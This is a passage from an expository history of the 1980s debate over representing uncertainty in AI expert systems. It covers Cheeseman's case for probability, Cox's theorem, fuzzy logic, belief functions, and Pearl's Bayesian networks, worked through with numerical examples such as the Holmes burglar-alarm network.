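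Cheeseman blamed most of these difficulties on the idea that a probability has to be a frequency. On that definition, an event with no earlier cases has no probability, and one success in one trial gives a probability of 1 for the next trial. People who define probability by frequency avoid these results by requiring many repeated trials, but then they can't assign probabilities from small samples. Cheeseman instead defined a probability as a measure of someone's belief in a proposition, given particular evidence. Two doctors who know different things about a patient can therefore give different probabilities for the same disease without either being wrong. Frequencies are still useful under this definition, because when trials can be repeated, the probability equals the frequency a person should expect.

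Cheeseman also claimed that two ideal reasoners with the same evidence should reach the same probability. Many people who treat probability as a degree of belief reject this, because the rules of probability do not determine the prior. Cheeseman needed a way to determine it, and this became the most vulnerable part of his defence.

Cheeseman's method also answered the complaint that Bayesian methods need vast amounts of data. Most combinations of symptoms are so rare that no hospital has seen enough patients with them to estimate what share have a given disease. He agreed that the known figures usually don't determine the joint distribution, and he proposed filling the gaps with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known figures.

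In the appendicitis example, 80% of patients with the disease are tender and 60% show guarding, so the share with both signs could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Entropy is highest at 48%, the figure that conditional independence gives (0.8 × 0.6). The independence assumption of the simple Bayes model is therefore a special case of maximum entropy, and Cheeseman called it the only consistent assumption for someone who knows nothing about how the signs interact.

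It can still be false, as in the version of the example where guarding added no evidence and the true share was 60%. Cheeseman replied that the program's predictions would then fail, and that its designers would learn from the failure what information to add. This is a good answer for a program that is used on many patients and given the outcome of each case, but it does not help the surgeon with the first patient.

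Critics of priors said that giving four possibilities a probability of one quarter each claims more knowledge than anyone has. Cheeseman asked them to imagine two dice, one normal and one loaded in favour of an unknown face. The probability of a six on the next throw is 1/6 for both, but someone who watches many throws will expect to revise the figure for the loaded die and not for the normal one. Revising it does not make the original 1/6 a mistake, because that figure was based on what the person knew at the time.

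A harder problem is that equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Five unknown concepts get 1/5 each, but if one turns out to be two, all six get 1/6. Cheeseman replied that this arbitrariness disappears when the possibilities are physical. If a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, equal areas should have equal probabilities. If the captain has since obeyed an order to sail to a particular latitude, but static hid which one, equal bands of latitude should have equal probabilities instead. The ocean is widest near the equator, so a square mile there is now less likely to contain the ship than one further north.

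Geometry shows how to divide the possibilities equally for a ship's position, but a doctor listing the causes of an infection has no such guide. The doctor could give equal shares to species, to strains, or to "bacterium" and "virus". A review by Raj Bhatnagar and Laveen Kanal in the workshop volume reported three objections to maximum entropy from Ben Wise and Max Henrion: the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities, it depends on the order in which one applies the known constraints, and nobody had explained why entropy was the right quantity to maximise. Cheeseman himself conceded that each complex case needed careful analysis. However, one can accept degrees of belief without accepting maximum entropy, as most designers of Bayesian networks did when they asked experts which variables were independent.

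Cheeseman's best reply to MYCIN's designers concerned their distinction between support and probability. Their example was a specialist who gave *Streptococcus* a probability of 0.7 after three favourable observations but was uneasy about the implied 0.3 against it. Cheeseman pointed out that they had left out the prior. If the prior is 0.01, the observations raise the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.01 to 0.7 and lower the probability of everything else from 0.99 to 0.3. The observations still count in favour of *Streptococcus*, and the 0.3 is the doubt that remains.

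In this example the observations have a likelihood ratio of 231. Doubling the prior to 0.02 would raise the posterior from 0.7 to 0.825, so a doctor who is unsure of the prior will also be unsure of the conclusion. One more finding with a ratio of 100 would bring both posteriors above 0.99. Cheeseman relied on this effect when he said that poorly known priors matter little when there is extensive evidence.

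He accepted that people estimate probabilities badly, so he proposed building expert systems directly from data, without filtering it "(badly)" through an expert. This was in some tension with his claim that probability does not need much data, and few fields of medicine in 1985 had enough records to build systems this way.

### When one number is enough

Many of the alternatives to probability used two numbers instead of one, so that a program could distinguish a well-founded 50% from a guess. Cheeseman tested whether this distinction ever changes a decision by imagining a black box that outputs decimal digits. Before any output appears, the probability that the next digit is 7 is 0.1. It is still 0.1 after 10,000 digits, in which each digit has appeared 1,000 times in no noticeable order.

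The person's estimate for the next digit is still 0.1, but they now expect further digits to change it very little. Probability theory can express this with a distribution over the possible values of the probability itself, whose standard deviation starts out large and falls to about 0.003. Someone who has to bet immediately needs only the 0.1, because a bet has the same expected utility for any distribution with that average. Someone who can pay to see more digits first also needs the spread, to judge how much they might learn. Cheeseman concluded that how many numbers are needed depends on the question, and that always using two was often "overkill".

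The argument assumes that people should choose by expected utility. A person who prefers a known 50% chance to an unknown one, and is willing to pay for that preference, will not accept this assumption. But most builders of expert systems had no objection to expected utility and no other theory of decision.

### Cox's theorem

Cheeseman also had a positive argument for probability. In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox had asked what rules degrees of belief must follow to be reasonable. Heckerman sets out the argument with three assumptions. The first is that a single real number can express a person's belief in a proposition. The second is that the belief in "*x* and *y*" depends only on the belief in *y* and the belief in *x* given *y*. The third is that the belief in "not *x*" depends only on the belief in *x*, and decreases as the belief in *x* increases.

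To see why the second assumption is plausible, consider how strongly someone believes that it will rain and the bus will be late. It seems enough to know how strongly they believe in rain, and how strongly they would believe in a late bus if it rained. Write *b* for belief and *g* for the unknown function that combines the two:

b(x and y) = g( b(x given y), b(y) )

Cox assumed that *g* is smooth. Heckerman, following later work by the mathematician János Aczél, assumed only that *g* is continuous and increases with each of its inputs.

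Now take three propositions. The belief in "*x* and *y* and *z*" can start from *y* and *z* together and then bring in *x*, or start from *z* alone and then bring in *x* and *y* together. The two routes must agree, so for any beliefs *u*, *v* and *w* that arise in this way:

g( u, g(v, w) ) = g( g(u, v), w )

Addition and multiplication both have this property. For example, 2 × (3 × 4) equals (2 × 3) × 4. Aczél proved that every continuous, increasing function with the property is addition on some relabelled scale. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can also choose a scale on which *g* is multiplication. On that scale, the belief in "*x* and *y*" is the belief in *x* given *y* times the belief in *y*, which is the product rule of probability.

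Under the assumption about "not *x*", negating a proposition twice must return the original belief, and the rule for negation must also fit the product rule. Cox showed that some fixed power of the belief in *x* and the same power of the belief in "not *x*" must then add up to 1. Raising every belief to that power preserves the product rule and makes the beliefs in *x* and "not *x*" add up to 1. Bayes' rule follows from the product rule because one can split the belief in "*x* and *y*" in either order.

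Cox concluded that relabelling can turn any set of beliefs that meets the assumptions into probabilities. The beliefs may start out on another scale, since odds of 1 to 4 and a probability of 20% express the same belief. His conclusion does not determine which probabilities a person should hold.

Cheeseman wrote that any method that represents belief by one number either is probability under another name or breaks one of Cox's basic requirements. Supporters of rival methods could reply by naming the requirement they rejected, and some had good reasons. Belief functions do not represent belief by a single number. Fuzzy logic gives "A and B" the smaller of A's and B's degrees of truth, however A and B are related. If "Mary is young" is half true, then so is "Mary is young and Mary is not young", even though the second statement has a probability of zero. Zadeh's supporters could say that vague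 words work this way, and that Cox's requirements were meant for propositions that are either true or false.

The proof had a gap. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that the theorem fails when there are only finitely many possibilities. Aczél's result needs the equation for *g* to hold for every triple of numbers in a range. A finite problem produces only finitely many beliefs, so the equation has to hold for only finitely many triples, and *g* can violate it for others. Halpern built a small finite example in which the beliefs satisfy Cox's requirements but no relabelling turns them into probabilities.

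One repair is to assume that the available beliefs come arbitrarily close to every possible triple of values. No expert system with a fixed list of yes-or-no variables meets this condition. Defenders of the assumption can say that a sound method should still work if someone adds an unlimited series of coin tosses to the problem, which would supply the missing values. That demand is reasonable, but it is an extra one that Cheeseman had not argued for. Nobody on either side of the 1985 argument in AI seems to have used the gap.

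### Zadeh on vague words

Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, asked how probability would represent the sentence "it is very likely that Mary is young", and how a program could use that sentence to work out how likely it is that Mary is not very young. Neither "young" nor "very likely" has a sharp boundary, and more information does not remove this difficulty. Someone who learns that Mary is exactly 31 has no uncertainty left about her age but may still hesitate to call her young.

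Fuzzy logic gives each age a degree of youth, which might be 1 at 25, 0.7 at 31 and 0.2 at 40. Zadeh usually treated "very" as squaring the degree, so at 31 Mary is very young to degree 0.49 and not very young to degree 0.51. If the ages 25, 31 and 40 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the likelihood that she is young is the average degree weighted by these probabilities, 0.83. The likelihood that she is not very young, calculated the same way, is about 0.25. Many other sets of probabilities also make it "very likely" that she is young, some fitting the phrase better than others, so the answer to Zadeh's question is a vague quantity around 0.25.

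This calculation uses probability throughout, so it supports adding to probability more than replacing it. It is a fair example for Zadeh's question, which was whether probability was sufficient.

Cheeseman replied by treating a vague category as a prototype plus expectations about how far its members differ from it. An object's degree of membership is then the probability of its observed features if it is a member. This works well for "bird" but badly for "tall". Few tall people are 2.20 metres, so that height is improbable even among tall people, yet someone of that height is clearly tall. Comparing the probability of the height among tall people with its probability among others would fix this, but it would still turn "is Mary young?" into a question about hidden membership, when Zadeh's point was that nothing is hidden once her age is known.

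Much of the disagreement was about what a program was for. When a doctor writes "high fever" in the notes, the term is vague, but the treatment depends on the patient's actual temperature and illness. To choose a treatment, a program needs to know how likely the doctor would be to write "high fever" at each temperature, which probability can express. Degrees of truth are more useful for a program that has to interpret or produce vague language, or control a machine by rules such as "if it is rather hot, open the valve a little".

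### Shafer on ignorance

Shafer objected that probability forces people to invent numbers when they know nothing. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, Shafer (1985) pointed out that belief functions predate Bayes, going back to George Hooper and James Bernoulli. Belief functions are most useful when evidence comes from sources that may have failed.

Suppose an infection has been caused by one of three organisms, *Streptococcus*, *Staphylococcus* or *E. coli*, and two laboratory tests disagree about which. One test names *Streptococcus* and works 80% of the time. The other names *Staphylococcus* and works 50% of the time. A test that works is always right, and a test that fails gives no information. The tests fail independently of each other.

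The two tests cannot both be working, since they contradict each other, so the belief-function calculation throws out that case, which had a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The case where only the *Streptococcus* test works has a weight of 0.4, the case where only the other works has 0.1, and the case where neither works has 0.1. Dividing these weights by their total, 0.6, gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The final sixth supports no organism in particular, so it goes to the whole set of three. The belief in an organism is the weight that supports it alone, and its plausibility is the weight that does not rule it out.

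Before calculating anything, a Bayesian must also specify how common each organism is and what a failed test reports. If the organisms are equally common and a failed test reports one at random, the probabilities are those in the last column.

| Organism | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| *E. coli* | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

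The Bayesian answer divides the uncommitted sixth equally among the three organisms. Shafer objected that nobody had any evidence for an equal split. If *Streptococcus* causes half of these infections and the other two organisms cause a quarter each, the probability of *Streptococcus* is 0.84.

Cheeseman answered that such critics never showed that an equal prior did any harm, and that a theory of uncertainty is valuable for the decisions it supports. Suppose the doctor should treat for *Streptococcus* alone if its probability is above 0.75, and order another test otherwise. The Bayesian orders another test. The belief function gives a range from 0.67 to 0.83, which includes 0.75, so the doctor remains undecided. Kanal and Lemmer, who had no stake in Cheeseman's programme, were surprised that intervals seemed to have no decision theory despite the enthusiasm for them.

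Still, a doctor who acts on 0.72 may be relying on an invented prior. A Bayesian can discover this by trying several priors and seeing whether the decision changes, as it does here. This is a workable substitute for the range, though it is more work for the doctor. In practice an expert usually knows something about which organisms are common, and belief functions have no natural way to include that knowledge except as another source of evidence.

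### Reasons instead of numbers

Other researchers wanted no numbers at all. Paul Cohen and Milton Grinberg had proposed in 1983 that a program should attach "endorsements" to its conclusions, recording the reasons for believing or doubting them. Suppose a program is 70% sure of two conclusions. One rests on a single vague report, so the program should look for more reports. The other rests on two good sources that contradict a third, so the program should find out why they disagree. Anyone who kept only the figure 0.7 could not tell these situations apart.

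Cheeseman found this part of their argument convincing. A probability summarises the evidence behind it, and a program that may have to revise the probability should keep the evidence too. But he denied that the records could replace the numbers. Reasons can show which diagnosis is most probable, which is enough for someone who must choose one but not for someone who can also wait. If appendicitis is the most likely of several diagnoses but has a probability of only 25%, the utilities in the earlier example give operating a score of 75 and waiting a score of 92.5. A surgeon who knew only that appendicitis was the most likely diagnosis would not know whether to operate or wait.

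Jon Doyle, another AI researcher, proposed in 1983 to keep expert systems' rules but replace their certainty factors with what he called reasoned assumptions. An investment program might recommend shares to a young client unless it had reason to think that the client would need the money soon. It would treat the recommendation as an assumption, record its reasons, and withdraw it if the exception applied. Experts often find it easier to say when a rule fails than to choose between certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.7. In Clancey and Cooper's experiment with MYCIN, using much coarser numbers hardly changed the choice of drugs, which suggests that experts' exact figures often mattered little.

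Cheeseman argued that rules of this kind treated a matter of degree as a matter of logic. "All birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be "most birds fly", which is one piece of evidence about a particular bird, to be combined with any others. He allowed that a program could treat propositions with probabilities very close to 0 or 1 as certain, because logic is easier to use, but this is risky in long arguments. If a conclusion depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a probability of 95%, the probability that all ten hold is only about 60%, and a program that records only that nothing contradicts them cannot calculate this.

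Doyle's method doesn't require anyone to supply numbers, and it gives sensible answers when the argument is short and the exceptions are well chosen. Cheeseman showed that the method was an approximation, but not that it was a bad one for the programs people were building.

### Lindley's challenge and the commentaries

Dennis Lindley, a leading British statistician, took up the argument in a statistics journal with *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Lindley, 1987). He claimed that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and challenged supporters of the alternatives by saying that probability could do better anything their methods could do. He worked through examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions and ended with one from forensic science.

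He also used scoring rules, which penalise a person's stated beliefs once the truth is known. A common rule adds up the squares of the errors. Suppose a test that works 80% of the time names *Streptococcus*, and someone reports the belief-function values of 0.8 for *Streptococcus* and 0 for its absence. If the organism is there, the penalty is 0.2² + 0² = 0.04. If it is not, the penalty is 0.8² + 1² = 1.64. Reporting 0.9 and 0.1 would have given a lower penalty in both cases, 0.02 or 1.62. Whenever the two numbers do not add up to 1, some pair that does has a lower penalty whether or not the organism is there.

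A supporter of belief functions can object that a belief of 0 in the absence of *Streptococcus* means only that there is no evidence of its absence, and is not a forecast. But then the number cannot guide a bet or a treatment by itself. Lindley's readers had to choose between a measure of evidence and a guide to action, and most people building expert systems wanted both.

In the same issue, Shafer's *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987) described belief functions as using probability "in a looser way" and admitted that they too needed more structure than a set of if-then rules could provide. Shafer argued that someone has to design a probability argument as well as put numbers into it, and that the real challenge for AI was to build systems that could do the designing. He and the probabilists agreed that loose collections of rules with numbers attached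 were inadequate.

Cheeseman continued the argument in 1988 with *An Inquiry into Computer Understanding*, in the journal *Computational Intelligence*. The journal printed his nine-page article with 22 commentaries and his reply, which was longer than the article. The commentators, listed in dblp's *Computational Intelligence, Volume 4* (1988), included Zadeh, Shafer, Pearl and Arthur Dempster, the statistician whose work Shafer had built on. They also included Hayes, whose defence of logic had given Cheeseman his earlier title. Some commentators made their opinions plain in their titles. Don McLeish wrote "In praise of Bayes", Russell Greiner "Against the unjustified use of probabilities", and Lenhart Schubert "Cheeseman: a travesty of truth". Zadeh called his commentary "a partial dissent".

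### Who changed their minds

By 1986 the argument had made probability respectable. Kanal and Lemmer were surprised that many authors interested in AI now called it the best numerical model of uncertainty, "when only a few years ago" many in the field had thought it inadequate. They also reported strong dissent, including from people who saw no use for any numbers. B. Chandrasekaran, who studied expert problem-solving at Ohio State University, thought that people use no single method to deal with uncertainty and that the search for a universal calculus was "pointless". Heckerman remembers that the critics were still in the majority, and that their main remaining complaint was that nobody had built a successful probabilistic expert system.

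Most of the committed opponents did not change their positions. In 1994 *Computational Intelligence* ran another exchange, which opened with a paper by the philosopher Henry Kyburg and included a response from Cheeseman (dblp, *Computational Intelligence, Volume 10*, 1994). Walley (1996) still compared Bayesian probabilities with belief functions, possibility measures (a relative of fuzzy logic) and ranges of probability as candidates for expert systems, and especially emphasized the ranges. But Neufeld wrote in *Directions in uncertainty reasoning* (1997) that the philosophical dispute had occupied much of the community's attention a decade earlier.

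Parsons thought that by the end of the 1980s the two sides had agreed to respect each other. But when he eavesdropped on the probabilists at the 1993 meeting, he found that they believed they had won. They said that probability now took little computation on real problems and was expressive enough for every real problem. In 1985 Cheeseman had argued only that it was expressive enough, and his paper gave no fast way to calculate probabilities in a large problem.

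## Pearl's Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl had been looking for a fast way to calculate probabilities since the late 1970s. In *Questions and Answers*, an essay in a volume honouring Pearl, Nilsson traces this work to the puzzle of how people reason quickly and well from uncertain information when the textbook calculations are impractically slow. Pearl concluded that people must be doing some crude version of the calculation, because everyday reasoning agrees so consistently with probability theory. He also concluded that, since people are fast, earlier probabilistic programs could not be slow for any fundamental reason, so the task was to find the right simplifying assumptions.

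Pearl started from a 1976 paper on reading by the psychologist David Rumelhart, who argued that readers work in two directions at once. They build words from letters and sentences from words, but their expectations about the sentence also help them to recognise the words. Someone who has read "the cat chased the" will probably read the next word as "mouse", even if half its letters are illegible. Bayes' rule also combines expectations with evidence, using the prior for the first and the likelihood ratio for the second. But neither MYCIN's certainty factors nor the rule network in PROSPECTOR, Duda and Hart's mineral-prospecting system, could reason in both directions. Pearl wondered whether the links in a diagram of variables could carry messages both ways, with a simple processor at each variable, rather as networks of neurons might.

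Pearl's *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982) attacked the "myth" that a respectable model of inexact reasoning had to distort or ignore some of the laws of probability. Its method worked only for trees, in which each variable has at most one direct cause. The next year, Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* extended it to variables with several causes. In a memoir, Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, remembers Pearl asking him in 1985 whether he preferred "Bayes net" or "Bayesian network". Purcell thought the second was more poetic.

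*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) gave the full theory. Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) expanded it to more than 500 pages, covered decisions, and compared probability with belief functions and non-monotonic logic. The diagrams had forerunners, including the geneticist Sewall Wright's work of 1921 and the influence diagrams of decision analysis.

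### What the diagram means

The story of Mr Holmes's burglar alarm comes from Kim and Pearl. Their version has only one neighbour, who telephones Holmes at work, and he hears the earthquake reported on the radio as he drives home. The story has five yes-or-no variables, and four arrows join each cause to its direct effects:

burglary → alarm ← earthquake

alarm → call

earthquake → radio report

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram like this, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, and a table for each variable. The table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it.

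To see what the arrows leave out, start with a formula that holds for any five variables. By the product rule, one can take the variables in any order and make each one conditional on all those before it:

P(all five) = P(burglary) × P(earthquake given burglary) × P(alarm given burglary, earthquake) × P(call given burglary, earthquake, alarm) × P(report given the other four)

This saves nothing. The five factors need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers, which add up to the same 31 as the full joint distribution. The saving comes from common knowledge about the story. Burglaries do not affect earthquakes, the neighbour reacts only to the alarm, and the radio station reacts only to the earthquake. Dropping the irrelevant conditions leaves:

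P(all five) = P(burglary) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm given burglary, earthquake) × P(call given alarm) × P(report given earthquake)

These factors need 1, 1, 4, 2 and 2 numbers, or 10 in all. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. If a network has thirty yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, each table needs at most eight numbers and the whole network at most 240, while the joint distribution needs more than a billion.

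The product also prevented the contradictions among probabilities that Szolovits and Pauker had been unable to resolve. In Pearl's example, an expert supplies joint probabilities for each pair of three variables. The three sets of numbers will usually conflict, so that no joint distribution fits them all. If the expert supplies only two pairs, many distributions fit, and some probabilities are left undetermined. Using one table for each variable, given its parents, avoids both problems. Any legitimate probabilities in the tables, together with the arrows, determine exactly one joint distribution.

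### Explaining away

Here are ten invented numbers for Holmes, who lives in an unlucky neighbourhood.

| Variable | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary today | none | 1% |
| Earthquake today | none | 1% |
| Alarm sounds | neither | 0.1% |
| | earthquake only | 30% |
| | burglary only | 90% |
| | both | 93% |
| Neighbour calls | alarm silent | 1% |
| | alarm sounding | 90% |
| Radio reports an earthquake | no earthquake | 0% |
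| | earthquake | 90% |

If there is a burglary and no earthquake, the neighbour may call because the alarm sounded, or by mistake when it did not. The probability of a call is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.811. The same calculation for the other cases shows what to expect over a million days.

| What happened | Days | Probability of a call | Days with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 100 | 83.8% | 84 |
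| Burglary only | 9,900 | 81.1% | 8,029 |
| Earthquake only | 9,900 | 27.7% | 2,742 |
| Neither | 980,100 | 1.1% | 10,673 |

The neighbour calls on 21,528 days, and there is a burglary on 8,113 of them. The call therefore raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to 38%. It also raises the probability of an earthquake from 1% to 13%.

Then Holmes hears the radio report. The station in this example never reports an earthquake that did not happen, so only the two rows with an earthquake remain. They contain 2,826 days with a call, and 84 of those have a burglary. The probability of a burglary falls to 3%, while the probability that the alarm sounded rises from 54% to 98%.

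Kim and Pearl wrote that the report "explains away" the alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent in general, but evidence for one makes the other less likely when Holmes also has evidence of an effect they share. If he hears the radio report without any news of the alarm, the probability of a burglary stays at 1%. People often reason this way. In Pearl's example, someone sees John staggering and assumes he is drunk again, then notices blood on his shirt and reconsiders. A doctor who finds evidence for one disease becomes less worried about others that could cause the same symptoms, although the patient may have more than one.

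MYCIN's method gets the Holmes story wrong, as the earlier comparison showed. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), traced the error to the rule "if the alarm sounds, then there is a burglary", which would need two certainty factors but can store only one. With the numbers above, an alarm multiplies the odds of a burglary by about 226 if Holmes has no news of an earthquake, but by only 3.1 if he knows there was one. Heckerman's conversion turns these into certainty factors of 0.996 and 0.68.

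Pearl's book made the point more generally, as Heckerman explains. If an effect of the alarm, such as a call, raises belief in the alarm, belief in the alarm's causes should rise too, but if one cause, such as an earthquake, raises it, belief in the other causes should not rise as a result. A certainty factor for the alarm does not record where the belief came from.

Heckerman and Horvitz also imagined a garbled broadcast, so that Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues. With ten yes-or-no clues, the rules would have to cover 1,024 combinations. If the clues are independent given the earthquake, the Bayesian network needs only one more arrow and two more numbers for each clue, or twenty numbers in all. They acknowledged that networks need more probabilities and more computing than simple rules, but judged that this is usually less of a burden than making the rules handle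 the same dependencies.

### Reading independence from the arrows

The arrows imply more independences than those assumed in drawing them. Pearl found a test, called d-separation (the "d" is for "directional"), for reading independences from the diagram alone. The test depends on the three ways two arrows can meet.

In a chain such as burglary → alarm → call, learning of a burglary makes a call more likely. But if Holmes already knows whether the alarm sounded, learning of a burglary doesn't change the probability of a call, because observing the middle variable blocks the connection between the other two.

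In a fork, such as alarm ← earthquake → radio report, two effects share a cause. The radio report raises the probability that the alarm sounded from 1.3% to 31%, although it has no influence on the alarm. If Holmes felt the earthquake himself, the report does not change this probability any further. Here too, observing the middle variable blocks the connection.

When two arrows point to the same variable, as in burglary → alarm ← earthquake, observation has the opposite effect. The two causes are independent until someone observes the alarm or one of its effects, and then they become dependent. The neighbour's call is enough, even though Holmes has not heard the alarm himself.

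Two variables are independent given some observations if every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction. An observed variable in the middle of a chain or fork blocks the path. A collision, where two arrows meet at a variable, blocks it unless that variable or one of its descendants has been observed. The only path between the burglary and the radio report goes through the alarm and the earthquake. The collision at the alarm blocks it until the neighbour calls. If Holmes then feels the earthquake, that observation blocks it again.

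A diagram with plain lines instead of arrows cannot fully represent the alarm story. Pearl notes that because burglary and earthquake become dependent once the alarm sounds, such a diagram would have to join them directly, losing the fact that they are normally independent. The independences in a Bayesian network, unlike the exact probabilities, hold however carelessly an expert fills in the tables. Darwiche (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, writes that a computer can run the test for independence in time proportional to the size of the diagram.

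A variable's close neighbours therefore shield it from the rest of the network. If Holmes knows the values of a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, no other variable gives him any more information about it. For the earthquake, these are the alarm, the radio report and the burglary. Pearl's method of calculation depends on this kind of shielding.

### Passing messages

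Pearl imagined a small processor at each variable that communicates only with the processors at neighboring variables. This risked circular reasoning, because two processors could keep raising each other's probabilities forever without new evidence. For example, a higher probability of a burglary makes an alarm more probable, which in turn makes a burglary more probable.

He avoided this by making each processor keep the support it receives from causes separate from the support it receives from effects. When it sends a message to a neighbour, it leaves out whatever came from that neighbour. He illustrated the idea with a murder trial. There are three suspects, and the police have a weapon with fingerprints on it:

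killer → last person to hold the weapon → laboratory report

The testimony so far gives the three suspects probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of being the killer. There is a 0.8 probability that the killer was the last to hold the weapon, and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two suspects. The message down the first arrow therefore gives the suspects probabilities of 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17 of having held the weapon last. The first figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1.

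The laboratory then rates how well the prints match each suspect at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. These numbers need not add up to 1, because the examiner judges each suspect separately. Multiplying them by 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the suspects probabilities of 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12 of being the last holder.

The message back to the killer variable uses only the laboratory's numbers. If the first suspect is the killer, the expected rating is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the figures for the other two suspects are 0.61 and 0.54. Multiplying the three ratings by the testimony's 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and rescaling gives 0.84, 0.09 and 0.08.

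Now the first suspect produces a strong alibi, which cuts the support for his guilt to a tenth. The products become 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.060 for him, 0.061 for the second suspect and 0.054 for the third. After rescaling, the second suspect is just ahead, with 0.35 against 0.34. Pearl's printed answer instead gives the first suspect 0.40 and leaves him in the lead, because Pearl multiplied by 0.84, a belief that already included the fingerprints, and so counted them twice.

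The Holmes network needs one more idea, because the alarm has two parents. Suppose Holmes has received the call and heard the radio report.

1. The call variable sends the alarm the numbers 0.9 and 0.01, which are the probabilities of a call if the alarm sounded and if it did not.
2. The report variable sends the earthquake 0.9 and 0, the probabilities of a report with and without an earthquake.
3. The earthquake multiplies these by its prior probabilities, 0.01 and 0.99. The results are 0.009 and 0, which rescale to 1 and 0, and it sends these to the alarm.
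4. The alarm works out how probable the call would be with and without a burglary, given what the earthquake has sent. With a burglary the answer is 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.01 = 0.838, and without one it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277. It sends both numbers to the burglary.
5. The burglary multiplies them by its prior probabilities, 0.01 and 0.99, and rescales. Its probability is 3%, as before.

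If Holmes has not switched on the radio, the report sends 1 and 1, which favour neither possibility. The earthquake then sends its prior, the alarm's message becomes 0.811 and 0.0136, and the probability of a burglary is 38%. If Holmes has no news of the alarm, the call sends 1 and 1. The alarm's message to the burglary is then 1 and 1 whatever the earthquake sends, so the radio report cannot change the probability of a burglary. Explaining away follows from the arithmetic at the alarm and needs no special rule.

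Sending one message in each direction along each of the four arrows gives every variable its posterior probability. A singly connected network has at most one path between any two variables, so it has fewer arrows than variables. A network of thirty variables therefore needs at most 58 messages, whereas finding one probability from the full joint distribution took about 537 million additions. Doubling the number of variables roughly doubles the work of passing messages.

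This assumes that no variable has many parents, because a variable combines messages by going through its table, and a yes-or-no variable with twenty yes-or-no parents has a table of more than a million rows. Trees need very little computation. Pearl counted 16 multiplications per update for a yes-or-no variable with two children. If all the processors work at once, the time depends only on the length of the longest path in the network.

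Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, adapted the messages to find the most probable combination of values for all the variables. This is closer to what doctors do when they explain a whole case, for instance by attributing a patient's decline to two disorders and a complication. Finding this combination takes no more work than finding the probability of a single disorder.

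### Loops

The method depends on evidence reaching a variable by only one route. Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, use an example where it does not. The season affects whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains, and both of these affect whether the pavement is wet:

season → sprinkler → wet pavement

season → rain → wet pavement

Suppose that half the days are in a dry season, when the sprinkler is always on and it never rains, and the other half are in a wet season, when it always rains and the sprinkler is always off. The pavement is then wet every day. But the pavement's node receives messages that give the sprinkler and the rain a probability of 50% each, and it combines them as if they were independent, so it calculates only a 75% probability (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) that the pavement is wet. When evidence arrives about the pavement, the messages can also circulate round the loop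 indefinitely without settling on the correct answer.

In *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, written for the 1985 workshop, Pearl favoured a remedy called conditioning. The program assumes that it is the dry season, which blocks the path through the season, so it can pass messages as usual. It then does the same for the wet season and averages the two results, weighted by how probable each season is given the evidence. Here both runs give 100%, so the average is also 100%, which is correct. Pearl observed that people also reason by cases when they ask whether a conclusion would hold under opposite assumptions.

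But each extra yes-or-no variable that the program has to fix doubles the number of runs, so fixing ten takes 1,024 runs. Pearl thought that finding the smallest set of variables to fix was probably a very hard problem too. He considered other remedies. A program can merge the sprinkler and the rain into one variable with four values, but merging more than three or four variables makes the tables huge and loses the network's structure. It can repeatedly choose values at random, which eventually gives the right answer but usually takes a very long time. Or it can add hidden variables that turn the network into a tree, if suitable ones exist.

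### Numbers from cause to effect

Kim and Pearl drew every arrow from cause to effect because psychological research, including a 1981 comparison by M. Burns and Pearl, suggested that people judge probabilities better in that direction.

Probabilities from cause to effect are also more stable. In the Holmes example above, the probability that an alarm means a burglary is 70%. It rises to 90% if Holmes takes the same alarm to a town that never has earthquakes, and to 82% if he stays where he is and burglaries become twice as common. Anyone who had written down the 70% would have to revise it each time, and would need to know about earthquakes to do so. The probability that a burglary sets off the alarm is a property of the alarm, so it stays the same in both cases.

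Drawing arrows from causes to effects also keeps the diagram small. Pearl's example is a detector that goes off if any of several coins lands heads. With ten coins, drawing arrows from the coins to the detector takes ten arrows. If the detector comes first in the order, each coin depends on the detector and on all the coins before it, which takes 55. Holmes's network would need 15 numbers instead of 10 if it started with the call and the report and worked back to the causes. Both versions describe the same joint distribution. Heckerman and Horvitz emphasized that experts can draw an arrow in whichever direction they find comfortable. Pearl thought that people agree about what is directly connected to what because they all put causes before effects.

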